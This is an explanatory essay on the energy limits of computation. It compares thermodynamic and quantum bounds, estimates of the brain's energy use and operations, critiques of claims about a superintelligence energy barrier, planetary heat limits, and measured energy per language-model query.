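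The laws of physics permit reversible computing to use less energy than the Landauer limit, but researchers disagree about whether it will ever be practical. Cannell argues that errors would build up, according to a summary of his views quoted in Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). An ordinary circuit removes noise at each step by erasing it, whereas a reversible one must let noise accumulate or use energy to correct it. David Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computation, doubts that the approach saves energy at all and says that statistical physicists see it as a "non-starter", according to *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), notes published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

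### The quantum limit on speed

Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on how fast a given amount of energy can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system needs at least

h / 4E

seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 changes of state a second. The machine only has to hold this energy and can go on using it, whereas Landauer's kT ln 2 is lost as heat at every erasure.

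Today's computers run far below this bound. A bit with 1 electronvolt of energy could change up to 10^15 times a second, hundreds of thousands of times faster than today's chips. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, and only if it turned all its mass into energy.

### Is the brain already near a limit?

If the practical floor were so high that the brain was already close to it, machines might match the brain's efficiency but could not go far beyond it. From that point, more intelligence would require more power, which would strongly support the claim that energy is the bottleneck.

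Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, claimed in 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. To send a single signal, a neuron pumps thousands of ions across its membrane and releases thousands of molecules, and each step wastes energy. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second at the Landauer limit, or about 670,000 bits for each of the 10^16 calculations a second that Takahashi attributes to the brain.

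In 2022 Cannell argued that this was the wrong comparison, because no brain or ordinary computer can work at the Landauer limit, and estimated what a practical machine would need to do the same job. In his account, a synapse, the junction between two neurons, multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. Random noise blurs the physical quantity it uses to do this, so a precise result takes many charged particles. By his formula, each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles, and an 8-bit result takes about 65,000. At roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. At his estimated rate of synaptic operations, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.

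Wires need about as much energy again. Cannell treated each nanometre of wire as a device that needs up to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit reliably. He took the brain to have a billion metres of wiring carrying about 10 bits a second, which gives up to 1 watt. The total is at most about 2 watts, compared with the roughly 10 watts he assumed the brain uses for computing. He concluded that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

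DaemonicSigil's 2023 reply disputes the assumption that a computer must lose as heat all the energy it uses to hold or send a bit. A reliable bit may well need a barrier of 1 electronvolt, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and must lose only kT ln 2 as heat. DaemonicSigil points out that Michael Frank, one of Cannell's sources, says the same. Moving a bit has no minimum energy loss. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. On this view, the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 1/19,000 of Cannell's figure.

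Cannell answered that conventional computers do lose all of that energy, as brains do, and that he had meant only such machines. When another commenter objected that he often omitted this qualification, he agreed to say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, the two sides hardly disagree about the laws of physics. DaemonicSigil's 0.32 electronvolts counts only the bits that a multiplication has to erase, and reaching it would take a reversible circuit that nobody knows how to make practical. Gietelink Oldenziel, who offered the prize for checking Cannell's claims, was unconvinced by the reply for much the same reason. But the physics version is a claim about what is physically impossible, and on that narrower point DaemonicSigil is right.

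Cannell's figure for wires is doubtful even for conventional machines. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disputes Cannell's claim that the wires in today's chips lose nearly as little energy as they ever will. The energy lost in charging a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a signal of 60 millivolts would lose a hundredth as much as one of 600 millivolts. An ordinary 100-metre copper network cable that carries 10 billion bits a second, with 5 watts of electronics at each end, uses about 10^-20 joules per bit per nanometre, a tenth of Cannell's minimum for a reliable wire. This shows that his figure is not a general minimum for wires, although the cable is far thicker than a wire in a chip or a brain, and thin wires may not be able to match it.

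Yudkowsky also objected, in Gietelink Oldenziel's thread, that Cannell's account doesn't explain why a synapse needs so much redundancy. Cannell replied that using many particles makes the multiplication precise. His answer is reasonable if synapses need about 8 bits of precision and must work with noisy physical quantities, but a digital circuit could get the same precision in another way.

Physicists outside the argument differ on how efficient the brain is likely to be. Wolpert thinks that because the brain uses so much energy, evolution has presumably made it highly efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. He notes that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Both could be right, since the brain may be very efficient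 for something made of cells and still use far more energy than the physical minimum.

Byrnes also doubted that the answer matters much for AI. In the same thread, he imagined a machine that matched a person but used a thousand times the brain's power, and said its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be $1.60 an hour. Cannell replied that all the energy the world produces, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such machines. But he agreed that chip supply was by far the tighter limit at the time.

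### Measuring intelligence per joule

The limits described so far apply to bits and operations. To say that physics limits *intelligence* per joule, we would need a way to measure intelligence and a reason to think it can't increase without erasing more bits. Two recent papers try to supply these.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as a weighted sum of its scores on a chosen set of tasks. Each score runs from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and harder tasks can have larger weights. Watts per intelligence is then the system's power divided by this sum, so a lower number is better. Perrier next assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, those that destroy information. This leads to a lower bound:

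watts per intelligence ≥ (F × kT ln 2) / (α × time)

The overhead F is the factor by which the hardware's energy use exceeds the Landauer minimum for the task. The other factor, α, is the most intelligence a method can get from one irreversible operation.

Perrier defends the assumption behind the bound by arguing that planning requires a system to merge and overwrite possible futures, which destroys information. But Bennett's method lets a machine work through such steps and then undo them, so planning may not have to destroy much information. The formula also doesn't limit α. A better algorithm would raise α and lower the bound, and the paper gives no way to find α's highest possible value, so the formula doesn't establish how much intelligence is possible per joule.

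The measure can rank systems that do the same tasks over the same period, once people agree on how to weight the tasks. Suppose one system draws 100 watts and scores 0.9 on routine work and 0.1 on hard problems, while another draws 300 watts and scores 0.9 on both. With equal weights, the first uses 100 watts per unit of intelligence and the second uses 167. If hard problems count ten times as much as routine work, the figures become 53 and 30, and the second system ranks higher. Perrier's own example ranks neuromorphic chips ahead of graphics chips and graphics chips ahead of general-purpose processors, but it uses assumed overheads rather than measurements.

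Takahashi and Hayashi use two measures, both in bits per joule. The first, for learning, divides the number of new bits a system has stored about the structure of its environment by the energy it used. They call this stored structure "epiplexity". The second, for control, divides a system's "empowerment" by the average energy its actions use. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes the system can reliably bring about through its actions. A robot that can choose among eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2 × 2 × 2 is 8.

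The Landauer limit implies that a system can learn at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. This holds only if the system reuses its memory and the energy total includes everything, even the energy used to prepare blank memory. For control, the same number is only a rough yardstick.

Their worked example compares two language models from the same family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, both trained on the same 300 billion tokens. A model that predicts text better can also compress it into fewer bits. The larger model compresses the test text to 2.98 bits per token, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules, so it saves about 0.1 bits per additional joule.

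The saving in this example grows with the length of the test text, and a text a thousand times longer would give 100 bits per joule for the same two models. The example also measures compression instead of stored structure, so it can't be compared directly with the physical ceiling. For both reasons, it doesn't establish that language models are more than 10^21 times below that ceiling. Takahashi and Hayashi say that such numbers depend on the benchmark and the accounting rules. With those fixed, researchers can use the measures to find which of two training methods learns more per joule. To rank a person against a language model, they would have to choose an environment for both to learn about, and decide whether the person's energy use includes childhood and the rest of the body.

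Larger models bring smaller and smaller improvements for each extra joule. The paper attributes this mostly to how learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses, not to thermodynamics.

### The heat the planet can shed

Even if each operation used much less energy, the total heat from computing might still reach a limit. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that thermodynamics, not data or capital, will be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades. Nearly all the energy a data centre uses becomes heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, but fossil fuels and nuclear power add heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel.

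The basic physics is sound, but Zhu and Zhu don't quantify the limit. The Earth can always shed more heat by warming up. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface that is 1% warmer in kelvins radiates about 4% more. Zhu and Zhu's description of the Earth's capacity to shed heat as close to its maximum is therefore misleading. The limit is how much warming people and ecosystems can tolerate. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the climate might change abruptly at some threshold, but they don't estimate where it is.

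The Earth's surface area is 510 million square kilometres, so 1 extra watt per square metre would total 510 terawatts, about 25 times all the energy people use today. That much extra heat is over a third of the present heating effect of human activity, which comes mostly from greenhouse gases, and might warm the planet by around three-quarters of a degree. Suppose that computing uses 50 gigawatts now, roughly the average combined power use of the world's data centres in 2024, and that all the new power comes from nuclear or fossil fuels. The table shows how long steady growth would take to reach 510 terawatts, and to match the world's present electricity supply of about 3.5 terawatts.

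| Growth in power used | Years to match today's electricity supply | Years to reach 510 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times a year | 5 | 12 |
| 30% a year | 16 | 35 |
| 12% a year | 37 | 81 |

Epoch AI measured the first rate for the largest training runs, and computing as a whole grows much more slowly. The last rate is close to the International Energy Agency's estimate of recent growth in data centres' electricity use. At every rate, computing's electricity use would reach the world's current total generation many years before its direct heat became a serious problem. If fossil fuels supplied the power, their carbon dioxide would trap far more heat over time than burning them released.

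There are ways around the limit, but each has a drawback. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover about 13 million square kilometres, an area larger than Canada, to supply 510 terawatts. Dark panels on pale desert would also absorb some sunlight that the ground used to reflect. Zhu and Zhu favour moving data centres into orbit, where they could lose heat only by radiation. A 1-gigawatt station at room temperature would need a two-sided radiator of about 1.1 square kilometres, even if it absorbed no sunlight.

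They also hope that AI will cut waste elsewhere, for instance by finding better routes for the world's 40,000 or so large cargo ships. They sketch four paths for civilisation. In three of them, it uses the savings to expand computing while total heat stays near today's level, to let total heat fall, or to expand computing until total heat approaches the limit. In the fourth, without AI, heat from the existing economy grows until it passes the limit. The sketches have no figures, so we can't judge from them which path is likely.

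The heat limit also applies to power use, which can grow more slowly than computation. If ordinary transistors became 60 times more efficient, as the estimated floor of 1 electronvolt might allow, 510 terawatts would support about 600,000 times as much computation as data centres perform now.

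## Measurements of the brain: how much it computes on 20 watts

To say how efficiently a brain computes, we need to know how much energy it uses and how many operations it performs. Physiologists have measured the energy quite well, but the number of operations depends on what we count as an operation.

### Where the 20 watts go

In the 1940s Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt found a way to measure how much fuel a living human brain uses. A volunteer breathed a little nitrous oxide while the researchers took blood from an artery and from the jugular vein, which drains the brain. They calculated the rate of blood flow from how quickly the gas concentration in the vein caught up with that in the artery. Multiplying that rate by the drop in glucose concentration between artery and vein gives the brain's glucose consumption. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a typical figure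 for young adults of 77 milligrams a minute. Burning one milligram of glucose releases about 15.6 joules, so the brain uses about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts.

The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight and uses 20% of the body's energy. In infants the share is closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). In *The restless brain*, the neurologist Marcus Raichle reports that a mental task often adds less than 5%, or under 1 watt, to the brain's resting rate, so most of the brain's energy use doesn't depend on the task.

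Cells first convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, and lose some of the energy as heat. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* gives figures of 31 ATP molecules per glucose molecule and about 20 kT of usable energy per ATP molecule. At those rates, 20 watts from glucose yields about 11 watts from ATP. Some researchers put the brain's power at 10 or 12 watts, but the difference matters little here.

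Much of the ATP runs pumps that maintain a voltage across the membranes of neurons by moving charged particles, called ions. When a neuron fires, ions rush in and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the synapses. There it can trigger the release of a chemical transmitter, which lets more ions into the receiving neurons. The pumps then have to move these ions back.

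David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used this in 2001 to draw up an energy budget for rodent grey matter. They estimated how many ions each step lets through and how much ATP the pumps need to return them. Spikes took 47% of the energy used for signalling, the transmitter's effects on receiving neurons took 34%, and holding the resting voltage took 13%. Clare Howarth and colleagues later revised these figures. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* summarises the revised shares as about 20% for spikes and 50% for effects on receiving neurons, excluding the cells' general upkeep.

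Lennie applied Attwell and Laughlin's method to the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He gave each neuron 17,500 synapses and assumed that half of them fail to pass on any given spike. On these assumptions, one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, or about 2 × 10^-10 joules. Nearly half of the cortex's energy supply goes to upkeep unrelated to signalling and 38% to maintaining resting voltages, which leaves only 13% to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause. That is enough for each neuron to fire 0.16 times a second on average. If active neurons fire 50 times a second, only one in 312 can be active at once. Even when Lennie chose extreme values for the uncertain inputs, all of which reduced the energy per spike, the average stayed below one spike a second.

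Other researchers attribute far more of the energy to signalling. Raichle cites estimates of 60% to 80%, though he warns that their basis is uncertain. Jan Karbowski, in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), assigns most of the cortex's energy to synapses, often 90% or more. He estimates that a primate synapse uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP a second. Dividing Lennie's total for the cortex by its number of synapses gives 170,000, so Karbowski and Lennie roughly agree on the total but disagree about which process uses it. In *Ask an Expert* (Richardson, 2019), Laughlin says that exact percentages are difficult to establish and vary between areas of the brain.

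Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the energy budget differently. They counted spikes and transmitter release as communication, and what a neuron does with the inputs it receives as computation. They estimated that computation in the human cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP and communication uses 3.5 watts. They also calculated that a neuron would get the most information per joule by collecting about 2,000 successful inputs for each spike, which is close to the number they derived from biological data.

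The fair comparison for a chip's 700 watts is the whole brain's 20 watts, not that 0.1 watts, because the chip's figure includes moving data as well as arithmetic. According to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

### What counts as an operation

Engineers know how many multiplications a chip performs because they designed its circuits. But *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) points out that in neurons, it isn't clear whether the unit of computation is the cell, the synapse or the single receptor molecule.

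The cortex's estimated efficiency depends heavily on what counts as an operation. By Lennie's figures, the cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, or about 9 watts, and its 19 billion neurons each fire 0.16 times a second, for a total of 3 billion spikes a second. If each spike counts as one operation, the cortex performs about 3.5 × 10^8 operations per joule, and an H100 is 4,000 times as efficient. But each spike travels to 17,500 synapses. If each arrival at a synapse counts as an operation, the cortex is about 4 times as efficient as the H100. If reproducing what happens at each arrival takes 100 arithmetic operations, the cortex is about 400 times as efficient.

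Better instruments alone might not show how much the brain computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter any part of the chip, but the methods revealed only patterns in the data, not how the chip processes information. Carlsmith also mentions the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

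### Carlsmith's four methods

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He did not try to count the brain's own operations.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, the model would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a range Carlsmith finds plausible. The low end assumes that a single multiplication or addition captures what a synapse does when a spike arrives, while the high end allows for more complicated chemistry and for learning.

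The functional method starts with how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith notes that one image-recognition program uses about 10^10 FLOPs per picture. If a patch of visual cortex making up 1% of the brain does equivalent work ten times a second, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because visual cortex does more than label pictures, and other regions may work differently.

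Carlsmith uses his limit method to estimate an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. At the Landauer limit, the brain could erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, it needs no more than 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

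The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies it using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a network. Treating synapses as links, it estimates that the brain traverses between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 edges a second, at most about ten times the rate of the supercomputers of the time.

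Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates. He also assumes the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy.

### The brain against the chip

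Dividing Carlsmith's range by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. The table compares this range with the figures for the H100 and for a site full of Rubin chips computing with 4-bit numbers.

| Assumed FLOP/s to match a brain | Operations per joule at 20 W | Brain against H100, 16-bit | Brain against Rubin site, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 3 times worse | 28 times worse |
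| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times better | 4 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times better | 360 times better |

The last column may favor the chips too much, because 4-bit arithmetic might not be precise enough for everything a brain does. The comparison is still defensible, since Karbowski cites growing evidence that a typical excitatory synapse has a limited number of distinct states. A chip that reached only a third of its peak rate at full power would be a third as efficient.

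The evidence Carlsmith gathered doesn't favour the common claim that the brain is a million times as efficient as a computer. For that to be true per operation, compared with an H100, matching the brain would have to take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is some 300 times the top of his plausible range, though he doesn't rule out a number that high. The million may come from unfairly comparing a whole data centre with one brain. It could also come from misreading *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki, 2025), which contrasts AI's energy demands with the 20-watt brain and soon afterwards mentions a gap of "roughly six orders of magnitude" between digital processors and the Landauer limit.

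If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do a brain's work, one H100 running at its peak could do it on 700 watts. Even if it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, 100 H100s could do it on 70 kilowatts, and many data centres already draw more than a thousand times that. On the table's estimates, the obstacle to building a machine that matches one person is the lack of the right software, or of the training that would produce it. Power could still limit how many such machines people can run.

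### Hoogland's case against the brain's advantage

In *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a 2022 blog post, Jesse Hoogland rightly objects to comparing the energy used to train a model with the power used to run a brain. He proposes comparing a trained model with a working brain, and the training of a model with the evolution of the brain.

Hoogland uses an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the working brain and counts all the power the body gets from food, about 100 watts, which gives 10^-13 joules per operation. He compares this with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts, or 6.7 × 10^-11 joules per operation. That is 670 times the human figure, though Hoogland puts the ratio at almost 500. He then argues that a computer can run almost directly on sunlight, whereas even a vegan who grows their own food captures solar energy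 100 to 1,000 times less efficiently than solar panels do. After correcting for this, he says, people and computers are about equally efficient.

Several readers objected to the correction, and one called it "basically cheating". It doesn't measure the brain's efficiency as a machine, since engineers who copied the brain's design wouldn't have to power it with food. It is relevant to whether a society gets more thinking from a field of crops or a field of solar panels. Hoogland could have made a better case by using an H100 instead of Fugaku, whose figure is for 64-bit arithmetic on general-purpose processors. For a 16-bit operation, an H100 uses only 7 times his figure for a person, even without the correction for agriculture.

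His comparison of training with evolution is weaker. He equates GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a bee because both run at about 10^12 FLOP/s. He estimates that evolving social insects took 10^38 to 10^44 FLOPs, while training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. One reader replied that a person's own learning is a better match for training. In a billion seconds, or about 31 years, a brain running at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 operations, about three times GPT-3's total.

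Another reader defended Hoogland by pointing out that one lifetime of learning rarely produces an expert. To produce one world champion at the board game Go, East Asian countries put tens of thousands of children through full-time Go schools, whereas every training run of DeepMind's program MuZero produces a player of that standard. This is a fair point about narrow skills, but the children also learn things MuZero doesn't, such as how to talk, cook and cross the road.

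### An equation for superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make the fullest academic case for an energy barrier. They argue that a machine far more intelligent than people would need more electricity than any country can generate, at least if engineers build it from present-day chips. Their "Erasi equation", short for Energy Requirement of Artificial SuperIntelligence, is

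E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power one human brain uses, which the paper puts at 12 watts. The efficiency factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain. G is the number of human brains the machine must match, and s is how far it must surpass them.

Stiefel and Coggan take f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, 10,000 times as many, so simulating the whole brain would take 2.7 gigawatts. They conclude that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times as efficient. The simulation also took more than 8 hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so they multiply by another 30,000, which gives f = 2.7 × 10^13.

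The arithmetic contains a mistake. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, so f should be about 7 × 10^12. Their estimate of 7.7 × 10^13 joules for one second of simulated human thought gives nearly the same figure. The correction lowers every result by a factor of four, which is far too little to affect their conclusion.

They set G at 8 billion, the world's population, because people achieve much more together than alone. They set s at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. By their estimate, the machine would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. If it had to surpass only one person, it would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

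The paper's preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses other inputs. It sets G at 8 million, assuming that 1% of people plan and coordinate for the rest and spend a tenth of their lives doing it. It also considers a machine that copies what the brain does without its precise biological detail, and is therefore 1,000 times as efficient as the simulation. The table compares some of the preprint's results with what the equation gives if f is calculated from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and an H100. That makes f 700 watts divided by 12, or about 58.

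| Source of f | Brains to match (G) | Power needed, with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| Blue Brain simulation | 1 | 9.7 × 10^14 W |
| Preprint, 1,000 times as efficient | 1 | 10^13 W |
| Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s on an H100 | 8 billion | 1.7 × 10^13 W |
| Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s on an H100 | 1 | 2,100 W |

A machine matching a single brain would need hundreds of times the world's electricity supply at the higher value of f, but only about as much power as an electric kettle at the lower one. The value of G matters nearly as much. Even with the lower f, a machine that matched all 8 billion people alive would need about five times the world's electricity supply. But 8 billion is surely too high a value for G, because most of what those brains do, such as seeing, walking and talking, is the same work repeated. Stiefel and Coggan also say that ten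 people working together don't achieve exactly ten times as much as one.

If they were right about f, a breakthrough in energy supply would help little, because no plausible number of fusion plants could produce 10^15 watts. They accept that superintelligence is possible in principle and recommend designing machines that imitate biology more closely.

### Simulating a brain and matching it

The main objection to f is that it measures what a computer needs to imitate the internal workings of neurons, which could be far more than it needs to achieve what the neurons achieve. Either machine looks very inefficient when it has to imitate the other step by step, as the reverse comparison shows. A person might take a minute to multiply two numbers with pencil and paper, during which the brain uses 1,200 joules. An H100 uses 7 × 10^-13 joules for the same multiplication. By this method, the chip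 is more than 10^15 times as efficient as the brain.

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They argue that simplified neurons would be inadequate because a real neuron's response depends on the shape of its branches, its internal chemistry and which of its genes are active. They say that leaving out the precise biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but that the machine would still need an impossible amount.

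Real neurons are complicated, but that doesn't show that intelligence needs all of the complication. Some of it may exist to keep a cell alive, or to get reliable results from unreliable parts. Some simulations need less computing power per neuron. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes one with 15 billion simplified neurons on 1,000 graphics chips, or about 1,000 times as many neurons per processor as in the Blue Brain example. But each neuron had only 100 incoming synapses, and the simulation's efficiency isn't evidence that it thinks.

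Better evidence comes from systems that don't simulate neurons. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. That is slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Stiefel and Coggan's simulation of a human brain would need 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at its slow speed, and 30,000 times that to run as fast as a real brain. Llama 3.1 writes essays and working code with about one fifty-billionth of the computation that the full-speed simulation would need.

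In 2020 Carlsmith listed some tasks a brain can do, which now serve as a rough test. One was to solve a complex software problem within an hour, and by 2026 language models solve many such problems. Another task was to get a perfect score within six hours on new problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics exam for undergraduates. In late 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. This falls a little short of Carlsmith's standard, since the problems were a year old and the model generated and checked many proofs for each. A third task was to review a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average referee. Models produce such reviews in minutes, but people disagree about how good they are.

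Stiefel and Coggan would not accept these successes as counterexamples. They exclude achievements in limited domains, such as writing text, and require a machine to match the highest human abilities, including acting on its own initiative and adapting to new situations. This is a reasonable definition of general intelligence, and today's models don't clearly meet it. Laying a footpath, which they cite as beyond any AI of 2023, is still hard for robots. But they also presume that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, which is the point in dispute. Language models have shown that this is false for a growing list of tasks that once needed a human brain. For the remaining tasks, we can't determine from the power a brain simulation would need whether machines fail because they perform too few operations or because they lack a good method.

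## Measurements of energy per task: people and language models

We can compare the energy a person and a language model use for the same task, such as writing a letter, without settling the dispute over what counts as an operation in a brain. We still have to decide which energy to count, and that decision often changes the answer more than the choice of model does.

### The energy of one answer

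Google has published the most complete measurement of a chat service's energy use. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run its Gemini assistant and divided their energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 864 joules. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory beside them 0.06, idle spare machines 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. A narrower method, which counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gives 0.10 Wh. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the model, make the chips, carry the prompt over the internet or run the user's phone.

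Prompts sent to models that use more energy also barely affect the median, however much energy they use. Google averaged the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

Other figures for short answers are close to Google's. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for a typical question to OpenAI's GPT-4o, assuming an answer of about 500 tokens. Altman gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query but didn't explain how OpenAI calculated it. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports a median of 0.31 Wh, including cooling, for simulated queries to models with more than 200 billion parameters.

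*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy used for many kinds of task. The estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the five that describe a mainstream service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Of these five, only Google's is a measurement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost all 134 estimates include the AI chips and most include cooling, but only one fully includes idle machines, and none includes the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

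The energy used for training is easier to include. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives Epoch AI's newer estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

### Serving many users at once

These figures are low partly because each chip serves many users at once. A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 can read in nearly 5 milliseconds at about 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for one token would take only 16 microseconds at the chip's peak rate. With a single user, the chip therefore spends about 300 times as long reading parameters as it needs for the arithmetic.

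The chip can process requests from several users together in a batch. With a batch of 64, it can fetch each parameter once and use it 64 times, producing 64 tokens in not much more time than it needs for one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 on one H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found savings of three to five times over the range of batch sizes they tested. Batches larger than 64 can save more. In *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), the energy for writing a token falls from about 0.22 joules in a batch of 16 towards 0.02 joules in a batch of 256.

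Batching explains much of the difference between published figures. One benchmark that processed requests one at a time implied about 1 Wh per answer for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, after Oviedo and colleagues adjusted the result for numerical precision. Two measurements with realistic batches gave 0.04 and 0.05 Wh. Oviedo's team concluded that estimates without batching had overstated energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

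The saving from batching is limited because users wait longer for each token as the batch grows, and every conversation needs its own working memory. Chung and colleagues could fit 512 ordinary chats with Qwen 3 32B on one Blackwell chip, but only 128 long reasoning problems, which used about twice as much energy per token.

### Long reasoning and agents

A reasoning model uses far more tokens because it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chung and colleagues measured open models and found that reasoning problems took about 7,000 tokens on average, while ordinary chats took about 700. The average response used 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) for reasoning and 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for chat, counting only the graphics chips. Oviedo's team estimates that a 5,000-token answer from a larger model uses 3.9 Wh, including the rest of the server and cooling.

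Using more energy doesn't reliably improve a model's answers. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics by 34.3%, while switching to a larger model raised it by 4.8% and used about the same energy as reasoning. On coding problems, the larger model improved accuracy nearly as much as reasoning did, and used 40% less energy than the small model used without reasoning. In the worst case, on a set of short programming exercises, reasoning multiplied the energy per query by 97.

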